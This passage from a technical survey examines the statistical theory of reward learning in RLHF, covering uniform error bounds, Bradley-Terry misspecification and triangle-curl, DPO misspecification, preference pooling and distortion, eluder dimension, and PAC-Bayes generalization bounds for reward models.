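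The function class changes how much coverage the learner needs. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows this for rewards that are linear in d features. It uses a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which implies that n well-chosen queries keep the variance of the estimate at *every* response below about d/n times the noise variance, however many possible responses there are. For 768 features, labels on about 5,800 well-chosen responses are enough to come within a factor of two of this bound. A rare response therefore needs no label of its own if the labelled responses determine all the weights.

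### Uniform guarantees from ordinary data

RLHF data are mostly samples from a language model, not queries designed to span a space. Statisticians have uniform guarantees for random samples too, meaning bounds on the largest error over all inputs. Fischer and Steinwart (2017), in *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms*, prove one for kernel ridge regression. When the data are spread roughly evenly and the target has s derivatives in an average sense, the largest squared error falls almost as fast as

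n^(−(2s−d)/(2s+d)),

compared with n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for the average squared error. With s = 2 and d = 1, the exponents are 0.6 and 0.8, so the uniform guarantee costs little. But the bound shrinks only if s is greater than d/2. For 768 inputs, the reward would need more than 384 derivatives. With fewer, a function can have a tall, narrow spike and still count as smooth on average.

Their general theorem allows uneven data, but its smoothness condition then depends on where the data fall. Consider a style that is unlike any other under the kernel and makes up one part in a million of the data. Under the strongest form of the condition (β = 2 in their notation, with a bound of 1), the true reward of that style can be at most 0.001 in size. Ridge regression gives scores near zero where it has almost no data, so this form amounts to assuming that those scores are nearly right. With β = 1, the true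 reward can be as large as 1, but the theorem gives no uniform rate for a kernel known only to be bounded.

Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, explains that these proofs do not carry over to ordinary deep networks because they require the estimate to be a weighted sum of fixed functions. Imaizumi obtains the best possible uniform rate for networks by changing the training procedure. The new procedure smooths the labels, then trains the network to fit them at the point near each input where its error is largest. The theorem also assumes that the density of the data is above some positive constant everywhere in the cube, so that every small neighbourhood receives its share of labels. This assumption is weaker than requiring the data to cover every response, but it is still far from true of text.

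Even when the class is restricted to neural networks, guaranteeing a small error everywhere can still require an infeasible number of samples. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers a target that is itself a network of known size. For 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units and weights of up to 2, guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 everywhere takes about 10¹⁶⁰ samples. This holds even if the samples contain no noise and the learner chooses each one after seeing the last. The number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The two differ because small networks can represent spikes so narrow that the samples miss them. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained on 1,000 points of a function of one variable had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest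 error of 0.19.

This too is a worst case, now over true rewards instead of reward models, and human preferences may contain no such spikes. The reply then depends on r* belonging to a smoother class, and even a slight departure from that class can lead to much larger errors. Lattimore and colleagues show that if the best linear function of the features is within ε of r* everywhere, the average error of least squares stays of order ε, but the guarantee on the largest error grows to ε(1 + √(2d)), even with their well-chosen queries. With 768 features and a misfit of 0.01, the guarantee allows an error of 0.4 and a regret of 0.8. They also prove that this growth is partly unavoidable. For some sets of features, guaranteeing a regret below 0.02 would take more than 10 billion queries.

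## Do comparisons come from one reward function plus noise?

Lattimore and colleagues considered a true reward that lies slightly outside the function class. There may also be no reward function, in any class, that reproduces the annotators' choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that there is one, but comparisons among only three responses can contradict this assumption.

### A consistent order that Bradley-Terry cannot fit

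Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 80% of the time. These preferences rank the responses consistently, but under the Bradley-Terry model an 80% preference means a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. Gaps add up, so A's reward must be about 2.77 above C's, and annotators would prefer A to C 94% of the time, not 80%.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit places adjacent rewards 0.97 apart. It predicts 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 87% for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, and more labels would not correct them.

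Very different groups of annotators could produce these same comparisons. They might all judge by one reward function but pick the worse response 20% of the time, however much better the other one is. A true reward then exists, and only the assumed form of the noise is wrong. Or 80% of annotators might rank the responses A, B, C and the other 20% C, B, A, all without making mistakes. In that case there are two reward functions and no noise.

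### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of misfit. Write f*(y, y′) for the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y′. The curl of three responses is

f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁).

If the log-odds are differences between rewards, each reward appears in the curl once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. Triangle-curl, written I, is the average squared curl of three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies responses for comparison. Wills and colleagues prove that I is zero exactly when some reward function satisfies the Bradley-Terry model.

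In the example, the curl is 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39, and its square is 1.92. If each draw is equally likely to give A, B or C, all three responses differ in 2/9 of the triples. The curl is zero whenever a response repeats, so I = 2/9 × 1.92 = 0.43.

Triangle-curl is also 1.39 for a true cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 61% of the time. The best fit gives all three responses the same score here, whereas it ranks them correctly in the consistent example. Triangle-curl therefore measures how badly a reward must fit the probabilities, and a large value does not imply that the reward ranks the responses in the wrong order.

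It is also specific to the logistic formula. With Gaussian noise, if people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they choose A over C 95% of the time. The curl is then −0.26, even though every choice came from one reward function plus noise.

### What a larger network can fix

The main bound of Wills and colleagues concerns excess loss, the amount by which a reward model's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probability for every pair. Let u(y) be the average log-odds of y against a randomly drawn response. For any class of reward functions r, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most

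(1/8) · inf E[((r(y) − r(y′)) − (u(y) − u(y′)))²] + I/24.

The left-hand term is approximation error, and the bound follows from two facts. Among all score differences, differences in u approximate f* with the smallest mean squared error, which is exactly I/3. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so the loss rises by at most one eighth of the squared error.

A larger network reduces only the approximation error. If u has smoothness s of at most 1 and depends on d inputs, this error falls roughly as (LN)^(−4s/d), where L and N set the network's depth and width. With s = 1 and d = 20, halving this error requires a 32-fold increase in LN. The finite-sample version adds estimation error, which shrinks with more labels. Neither a larger network nor more labels changes the curl term, which is 0.018 in the 80% example. The best fit in that example has an actual excess loss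 of 0.012.

Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of δ²I/6, assuming that all the true preference probabilities and all the probabilities the reward class can predict lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.125, which just allows the best fit in the example, the bound is 0.0011. The second derivative of the loss is at least δ(1 − δ) in this range, so the bound could be raised to δ(1 − δ)I/6, which gives 0.0078.

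These conditions exclude pairs on which annotators are nearly unanimous and networks with unbounded scores. If developers clip scores between −3 and 3, δ has to be below 0.0025. The curl term in the upper bound is then about 40,000 times the lower bound, or 100 times with the better constant. The theorem therefore proves that some loss is unavoidable but bounds its size only loosely.

Excess loss need not produce wrong choices either. By a standard inequality, the shortfall in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For the best fit in the 80% example, that bound is 15 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the fit ranks the options correctly.

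### What the fit recovers when the model is false

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights do not affect the result if the true probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model, but otherwise they can change which response ranks first.

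For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 80% and B to C 90%. A majority prefers A to either alternative, and A gets the highest reward if all pairs are equally common. But if annotators compare A with B less than half as often as they compare each of them with C, B gets the highest reward, because its wider margin over C then outweighs the direct evidence that A is better than B.

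Pukdee and colleagues tested convergence on artificial data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them but the closest reward stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached this closest reward with both the original and the altered preferences. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered ones.

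They also say the model is sure to hold if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. The reward is then the logarithm of how many times more common a response is among chosen responses than among rejected ones. Developers break this condition when they create a chosen response by editing the rejected one.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this to a common way of building datasets. A language model writes N responses, and an oracle that makes no errors marks the best one as chosen. If the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same model, Bradley-Terry holds exactly. The apparent noise comes from fresh draws that happen to be better than the chosen response. When every single response is rare, the learned reward is approximately

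(N − 1) · ln F(y) + constant,

where F(y) is the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. This ranks responses correctly, but N determines the size of the gaps. The best response scores 2.1 above the median one when N = 4 and 10.4 above it when N = 16. If the candidates came from the reference policy and τ = 1, the optimal penalised policy is exactly best-of-N sampling.

In practice, developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, choosing either a random one or the worst one. The better response then wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' learned rewards grows. For bounded convex classes of rewards, the paper shows that as N increases, the fitted reward approaches the one learned from fresh draws. These results show that the size of a learned reward can reflect how a developer built the dataset instead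 of how strongly anyone preferred a response. They assume a latent reward, so they cannot establish whether people have one.

### How features hide disagreement

A reward model must give the same score to two responses with identical features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this constraint to divide the excess loss exactly into two parts. Embedding loss comes from merging responses that annotators treat differently. Agreement cost is the misfit between the reward and the preferences that remains after merging.

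Their example is a cycle of three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. With one binary feature, the first and third responses look identical. Their chances against the second average 50%, so a constant reward fits the merged preferences perfectly. With two features, all three responses are distinct, and no reward can fit the cycle.

Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. In their example, however, the total excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses with either set of features. All of it is embedding loss with one feature and agreement cost with two. With unlimited data, exact training and no restriction on the scores, finer features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model can ignore the extra detail and copy a coarser model's scores. In the paper's experiments the total was often lowest at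 an intermediate number of dimensions, which must have some other cause, such as imperfect fitting.

### When the policy is too limited

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can go wrong even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. It treats τ · log(π/π_ref) as the reward, so it can represent only rewards that correspond to a policy the language model can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO converges to the closest such reward, again weighted by how often each pair appears.

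In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy produces them equally often. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses weights e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so lowering θ favours the best response. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them. The best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy.

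This happens if comparisons of the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each of the other two pairs. A separate reward model would learn all three rewards correctly from the same data, and optimising the policy against it would lower θ. Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to bring its solution closer to that of two-stage RLHF. AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

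### Pooling people who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they received. It proves that, when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating another response and corresponds to a well-known voting rule.

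Borda count can disagree with average benefit. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 to the 20% of users who qualify and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the reward model gives lower scores to answers that include it.

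Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. As a voting rule, Borda count also sometimes lets annotators gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

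Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can cost. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably they choose the better response. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

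(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. For β = 5, this is 2.5.

A good Bradley-Terry fit doesn't show that the reward measures average utility. Let β = 5, and suppose that 9.2% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.04. Every pair then splits 50–50, because a few strong preferences for A balance many weak ones against it. Triangle-curl is zero and a constant reward fits the comparisons perfectly, even though A's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other response.

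RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 for β = 5. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In the construction behind this result, almost all comparisons involve a response C, so the fit ranks A and B in the wrong order, as in the 60–80–90 example. The reference policy almost never produces C, so the limit restricts the trained policy to A and B. The construction requires comparisons of responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself.

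### Evidence from real preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. They trained models that output a mean and a variance for each response, then calculated r², the share of the variation in estimated utility that the text explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. Random mistakes by annotators also lower r², but the drop after combining the datasets suggests that one score is a poor summary of two different questions.

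Pooling the two objectives also affected which responses the models scored higher. On prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time when trained on harmlessness, 52.4% when trained on helpfulness and 25.1% when trained on both. For a model that estimated a full distribution of utilities, the figure was 32.1% when responses were ranked by their mean utility. Ranking them by a very low quantile reduced this to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%.

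Accuracy on held-out labels is a poor test of the Bradley-Terry model. The ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness agreed with 72.6% of held-out labels, but if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and every reward gap were 1, even the true reward would predict only 73% of labels correctly. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and found accuracies from 74% to 82% on a common test set. Those test labels came from a reward model, so a single score per response explained them by construction.

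That experiment is better evidence about coverage. Its measure of connectivity extends λ₂, which measures how well comparisons link responses, to any class of rewards. The SHP dataset had smaller reward gaps than HH-RLHF but almost five times its connectivity to the test data, and gave 78% accuracy, compared with 74% for HH-RLHF.

Dong and colleagues looked for misfit in joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. The agreement cost rose as they used more dimensions to distinguish the items. For the jokes and sushi, they derived comparisons from each person's own ratings or rankings, so no individual's comparisons could be cyclic. Any misfit in those two datasets comes from pooling people or from sampling error.

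Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work. Estimating it requires repeated comparisons of all three pairs among the same three responses, whereas a typical dataset has one label per pair and uses each response once. With 100 labels per pair, the estimated curl in the 80% example would have a standard error of about 0.43, small enough to distinguish 1.39 from zero. That would take 300 labels for one triangle, although averaging over many triangles would take fewer labels for each.

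### Replacing the reward with pairwise preferences

Statisticians can instead directly estimate the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′, without giving each response a score. If the labels come from the population of interest, each label is by definition an unbiased estimate of this probability, so cycles and disagreement no longer violate the assumption about noise. Wills and colleagues show that minimising the logistic loss over all pairwise predictors recovers the true probabilities.

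The nonparametric framing still applies after this change, but estimation becomes harder because the function now depends on the features of both responses, which doubles the number of inputs. Sun and colleagues avoided this by scoring both responses with the same network. Systematic errors such as length bias also remain, because the target is still whatever annotators choose.

Without a reward there is no highest-scoring response, so "the best policy" needs a new definition. The usual one is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If one response beats every other, this policy always produces it, so it still produces A in the 80% example. In a symmetric cycle of three responses, it produces each a third of the time.

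The equilibrium can differ from the Bradley-Terry choice. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first because it beats B so often. The equilibrium policy chooses C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. A policy that always chose A would lose to C 60% of the time.

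Gölz and colleagues prove that this approach, called Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion, even with a limit on how far the policy may move. It still cannot detect the strong minority preference in the 50–50 example, because the comparisons contain no information about it.

A policy can do better if it knows something about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group in a list of possibly overlapping groups, using a policy that can answer different groups differently. With people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, they reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group to 1.08, from 1.28 under Nash learning. The best policy then depends on which groups the developer lists.

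Regret also needs a new definition. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use the gap between one half and the policy's lowest win probability against any opponent, adjusted for a penalty on both policies. In the symmetric cycle with probabilities of two thirds, a policy that always produces the same response has a gap of 1/6 without a penalty. Their preference model is parametric and can represent cycles because it combines the features of the two responses through an unknown matrix. They prove that, for a broad family of penalties, the gap is at most proportional to the squared error of the estimated matrix. Without a penalty, their bound is proportional to the error itself, which is larger when errors are small. Both bounds average the error over the responses that the learned policy produces, not over the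 training data, so their guarantees need a coverage assumption, as the earlier guarantees for scalar rewards did.

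## Do complexity measures predict the errors of deep networks?

All the guarantees so far depend on the size of the function class, measured by smoothness and dimension, by the decay of a kernel's eigenvalues or by the number of weights. Learning theorists also have measures of size that apply to any class, including the functions a neural network can represent. These measures give reasonable values for linear rewards, but for deep networks the classical ones are usually too large to give a useful guarantee. Yet reward models with billions of weights learn from tens of thousands of comparisons.

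### Four measures of size

One example is a linear class, in which each function is a weighted sum of d features. The feature vector has length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most R.

The covering number, which Sun and colleagues used to measure their scoring networks, is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within ε at every input. For one fixed function and a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that the average loss on n labels differs from the true loss by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens for at least one of N functions is at most N times as large, so keeping all N differences within t takes about log N/(2t²) labels. With 768 features, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, log N is at most 2,340, and about 117,000 labels bring t down to 0.1.

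The bracketing number instead counts pairs of functions, called brackets. The lower and upper functions in each pair are at most ε apart, and every member of the class must lie between the two functions of some pair. Analyses of maximum likelihood often use brackets because the upper function limits the likelihood of every function below it.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. To calculate it, we attach a random sign to each of n inputs, find the function in the class whose values correlate best with the signs, and average that correlation over all choices of signs. For the linear class, the result is at most R/√n, however many features there are. If the loss changes no faster than the score, the resulting bound requires about 1,000 labels, compared with 117,000 for the covering argument.

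The eluder dimension measures how many times a learner can be surprised. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, … such that, for every i, some function f_i in the class satisfies

Σ_{j<i} (f_i(x_j) − f*(x_j))² ≤ ε² and |f_i(x_i) − f*(x_i)| > ε,

where f* is the true function. In other words, f_i fits everything the learner has seen and is still wrong about the next input. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use this version of the definition and show that the linear value is of order d·log(R/ε). *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives an upper bound with explicit constants.

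| Measure | Linear class | d = 768, R = 1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log covering number | about d·log(R/ε) | 1,770 to 2,340 |
| Log bracketing number | about d·log(R/ε) | at most 2,850 |
| Rademacher complexity | at most R/√n | 0.01 for 10,000 labels |
| Eluder dimension | about d·log(R/ε) | at most 26,000 |

These measures can give very different values. Suppose answers have up to 1,000 words, and the reward is 1 for answers of at least k words and 0 for shorter ones. If k can be anything from 1 to 1,001, there are 1,001 possible reward functions, so the log covering number is at most 6.9. Now suppose the true reward is always 0 and the learner sees answers of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, setting k to the next answer's length fits all the earlier answers but gives the wrong reward for the next one, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. A learner that chose its own questions could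 find k with about ten of them.

The eluder dimension can also be small for functions that are far from linear. Li and colleagues consider rewards that depend on whether an even number of certain yes-or-no features are present. With 40 features the eluder dimension is at most 40, but a generalised linear model (a weighted sum passed through an increasing function) would need about a million features to represent the same set of reward functions.

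### Guarantees for preference learning

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses these measures to analyse a learner that runs two policies in each round and receives a person's judgement of which behaviour was better. The learner keeps every preference function that fits these judgements nearly as well as the best one. Among the policies that could still be near-optimal, it runs the pair on which these functions disagree most. The eluder dimension limits how long such disagreements can last, so total regret after K rounds grows only as √K, times a polynomial in the length of each round and in a complexity term that combines eluder dimensions with log covering numbers. The theorem does not need a reward function, because it measures regret against a Nash equilibrium policy.

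The logistic formula makes the eluder bound much larger. For a generalised linear model, Chen and colleagues multiply the linear value by the squared ratio of the link function's steepest slope to its shallowest. For the Bradley-Terry model, this factor is about 6 if rewards differ by at most 2, about 1,400 if they differ by at most 5, and about 30 million if they differ by at most 10. Li and colleagues describe whether the full factor is necessary as an open question.

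*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) separates the human labels from the reinforcement learning. Its interface keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the comparisons so far. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of some behaviour and all the remaining functions nearly agree on it, the interface returns a value without any new human comparisons. Otherwise, people compare the behaviour with a fixed reference many times, and the interface turns the win rate into a reward and discards the functions that do not fit.

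The number of comparisons then follows in two steps. Disagreements can occur about D times, where D is the eluder dimension. Settling each one takes about D/(ε²α²) comparisons, where ε is the accuracy required of the reward and α is the smallest slope of the link function. The total is about

D²/(ε²α²),

however many behaviours the algorithm tries. With D = 768, ε = 0.1 and reward gaps of up to 2, this comes to about 5 billion comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues assume that the link function is known, and they prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if there are even two candidates for it.

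A noise margin removes the dependence on ε. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, ask people whether an action is good or bad, and assume that each answer is right with a probability above 1/2 + Δ. Their learner repeatedly picks the action in a pool on which plausible reward functions differ most. Like the kernel methods discussed earlier, it makes these picks before seeing any labels. The remaining disagreement falls below Δ everywhere in the pool after about D²/Δ² labels per time step, where D is now the larger of two dimensions, one from eluder sequences and one from covering numbers. The learner then classifies every action in the pool correctly with high probability.

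For D = 768 and annotators who are right 80% of the time, this is about 6.6 million labels. In a small simulation with a linear reward, Kong and Yang came within 0.02 of the best policy with about 70 labels when they chose the questions actively, and with about 200 when they did not. The margin also rules out the length bias discussed earlier, because it does not allow a majority of wrong answers for any action.

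In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) replace the set of plausible rewards with random draws from a distribution over reward models, and ask for a comparison only when the draws disagree. This is easier to compute, and developers could approximate it with several separately trained reward models. For nonlinear rewards, the guarantee again requires a more general kind of eluder dimension to be small.

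### A single ReLU unit

The eluder dimension becomes exponential for the simplest neural network. Li and colleagues consider a single ReLU unit, max(0, ⟨θ, x⟩ + b), with parameters of total length at most R. They prove that its eluder dimension is at least

(R/4ε)^(d/2).

With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 9,500 for 20 inputs and more than 10^152 for 768 inputs. A linear reward with 768 inputs has an eluder dimension of at most 26,000 at the same scale.

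The proof spreads points over a sphere so that no two are close together. For each point, some ReLU unit is positive there and zero at all the others. A learner that has seen only zero rewards therefore cannot rule out a positive reward at any point it has not yet tried, and the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−1)). They also proved that the difficulty lies in the problem and not just in the measure, since finding the best action for a single ReLU unit takes a number of trials exponential in d, even without noise. For example, if the reward is max(0, ⟨θ, a⟩ − 0.9) and actions are directions in 20 dimensions, only about one direction in 70 million gives a positive reward.

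The choice of function class can do harm even when the true reward is simple. Dong and colleagues describe an optimistic learner whose function class includes two-layer networks, although the true reward is linear. It keeps checking for narrow peaks that do not exist, so it needs exponentially many trials. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that in this case, with ε = 1/T, the usual regret bound after T rounds grows at least as T^(d/2), where d is the number of inputs. For three inputs that is T^1.5, although a learner whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can't lose more than T.

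These results concern the search for a global optimum. Dong and colleagues show that an approximate local optimum, which small changes can hardly improve, is much easier to find. Their algorithm's regret relative to such points depends on a sequential form of Rademacher complexity, in which an adversary may pick each input after seeing the earlier random signs. For two-layer networks, the average regret over T rounds falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. This rate does not depend on the number of inputs. Developers of language models start from a good reference policy and improve it in small steps, so a local guarantee is arguably closer to their needs, although this one assumes noiseless rewards.

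### Random labels and uniform convergence

Classical complexity measures also failed to predict average error on fresh data from the training distribution, a more modest goal than finding the best action. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of 50,000 training images with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them perfectly. A class that can fit every pattern of signs has a Rademacher complexity of 1, the largest possible value for outputs between −1 and 1, so the usual bound on its test error is useless. Yet the same networks generalised well when they trained on the real labels.

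One response was to measure only the functions that training reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, showed that this can also fail. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lay on, and it classified new points well. Then they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network got nearly all the moved points wrong, although they were as typical a sample as the original ones. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every function in a set at once, on almost any sample. It therefore has to allow for samples like this one, so it cannot guarantee an error much below 100%.

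### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which charge for how far training moves a model from a starting distribution chosen before seeing the labels. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) states the standard bound for reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))],

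where P is the starting distribution over reward models, Q is the distribution after training, and both errors are averages over Q.

Suppose a reward model gets 25% of 100,000 training comparisons wrong. A guarantee that it does better than a coin flip on new pairs requires a divergence below about 12,500 nats. If P gives shorter descriptions a higher probability, a developer must be able to describe how the trained model differs from the pretrained one in about 18,000 bits, or 2.3 kilobytes. A billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 2 gigabytes, so the guarantee depends on how far the fine-tuning update can be compressed.

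Compression has produced error bounds lower than the error rate of random guessing, even for large language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that many of these bounds hold only for an altered network. One of them covers a version of LLaMA 2 with its weights rounded to 2 bits, and the original model might behave differently. The paper instead bounds the error of the trained network as it stands.

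*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the features a model uses from a dictionary rather than by its weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, the upper bound on GPT-2 Small's loss is 14.8 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.4. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.6 bits, compared with 18.0 for guessing and 6.4 measured. With only 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.1 bits, which is worse than random guessing and so guarantees nothing.

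Bounds are easier to obtain when developers change only the prompt of a language model used as a judge. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a description length of about 216 in natural-log units. With 1,000 labels, this adds 34 percentage points to the error bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds with more informative starting distributions. If a starting distribution that favoured fluent text reduced the description length per token from 10.8 to 3, the prompt would add 19 points instead.

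*VRM* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the share of pairs that a reward model with hidden variables ranks in the wrong order, and argues that ordinary reward models have a looser bound. But a looser upper bound does not imply a larger error, and these bounds cover only average error, not regret.

### Low intrinsic dimension and composition

Defenders of the statistical view can reply that we should not worry about the worst function in the class. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) combines two kinds of structure that make a function easier to learn. The inputs may lie near a set of low intrinsic dimension, measured by how fast the number of small cubes needed to cover the set grows as the cubes shrink. The function may also be built in stages from simpler ones, each of which depends on few inputs or acts on a low-dimensional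 set.

They prove that the squared error then falls, up to logarithms, as

n^(−2s*/(2s* + d*)),

where d* and s* are the dimension and smoothness of the hardest component, the one with the largest ratio d/s. Suppose a reward first scores several qualities of a response, using five inputs and two derivatives for each. It then combines the scores through a rougher function with one derivative, on a set of dimension 4. The ratios are 2.5 and 4, so the combining step sets the rate at n^(−1/3). Halving the error takes 8 times as many labels, even if the embedding has 768 numbers, for which the classical rate gave a factor of 10^58.

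The inputs only have to be close to a low-dimensional set, because the theorem depends on how many cubes it takes to cover them at the scale of the desired accuracy. Nagler and Langer cite evidence that the internal representations of language models concentrate near such sets, but they leave transformers to future work. Their regression theorem also assumes squared loss, Gaussian noise and an exact best fit.

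Low dimension helps less once a policy is trained against the reward model. The theorem controls the error only on the set where the data lie, and the policy may produce responses whose embeddings lie elsewhere. In a 768-dimensional space, embeddings can move off a 4-dimensional set in many directions.

Logarithmic factors in error bounds deserve more attention than they usually get. Earlier bounds for fully connected networks contained a factor of (log n)⁴, where n is the sample size. Nagler and Langer note that, for a function with one derivative and ten inputs, such a bound gets worse with more data until n passes 10 billion. In *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, Nagler (2026) removes the logarithms and allows training to fall slightly short of the optimum. The resulting bound for networks matches Stone's lower bound.

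The networks in these theorems are still much smaller than reward models. For a network of width N and depth L whose weights are at most B in size, the log covering number is of order N²L²·log(NB), and it is infinite if the weights are unbounded. Nagler obtains the optimal rate by choosing a network whose log covering number is about n^(d/(2s+d)), which is about 15,000 for 100,000 labels, s = 2 and 20 inputs. By the first formula, a fully connected network 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep, with weights of at most 1, has a log covering number of about 10^11. The theorem therefore explains why a network of the right size learns quickly, but not why a network whose log covering number is millions of times larger also does.

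Another way to avoid slow rates in high dimensions is to replace smoothness with a different condition. In *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, Ma and Yang (2026) study functions with little weight on high frequencies. They prove a rate of n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)), up to logarithms. This is always faster than n^(−1/2), so halving the error bound takes less than 4 times as many labels in any dimension. But the condition becomes more demanding as the dimension d grows. By a standard result they cite, ordinary smoothness guarantees it only if the function has about s + d/2 derivatives, which is 386 for s = 2 and 768 inputs.

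### Wide networks as kernels

Very wide networks offer a more direct link to the kernel framework of Bhatia and colleagues. Under suitable scaling, each weight in such a network barely moves during training, so the output is almost linear in the changes to the weights:

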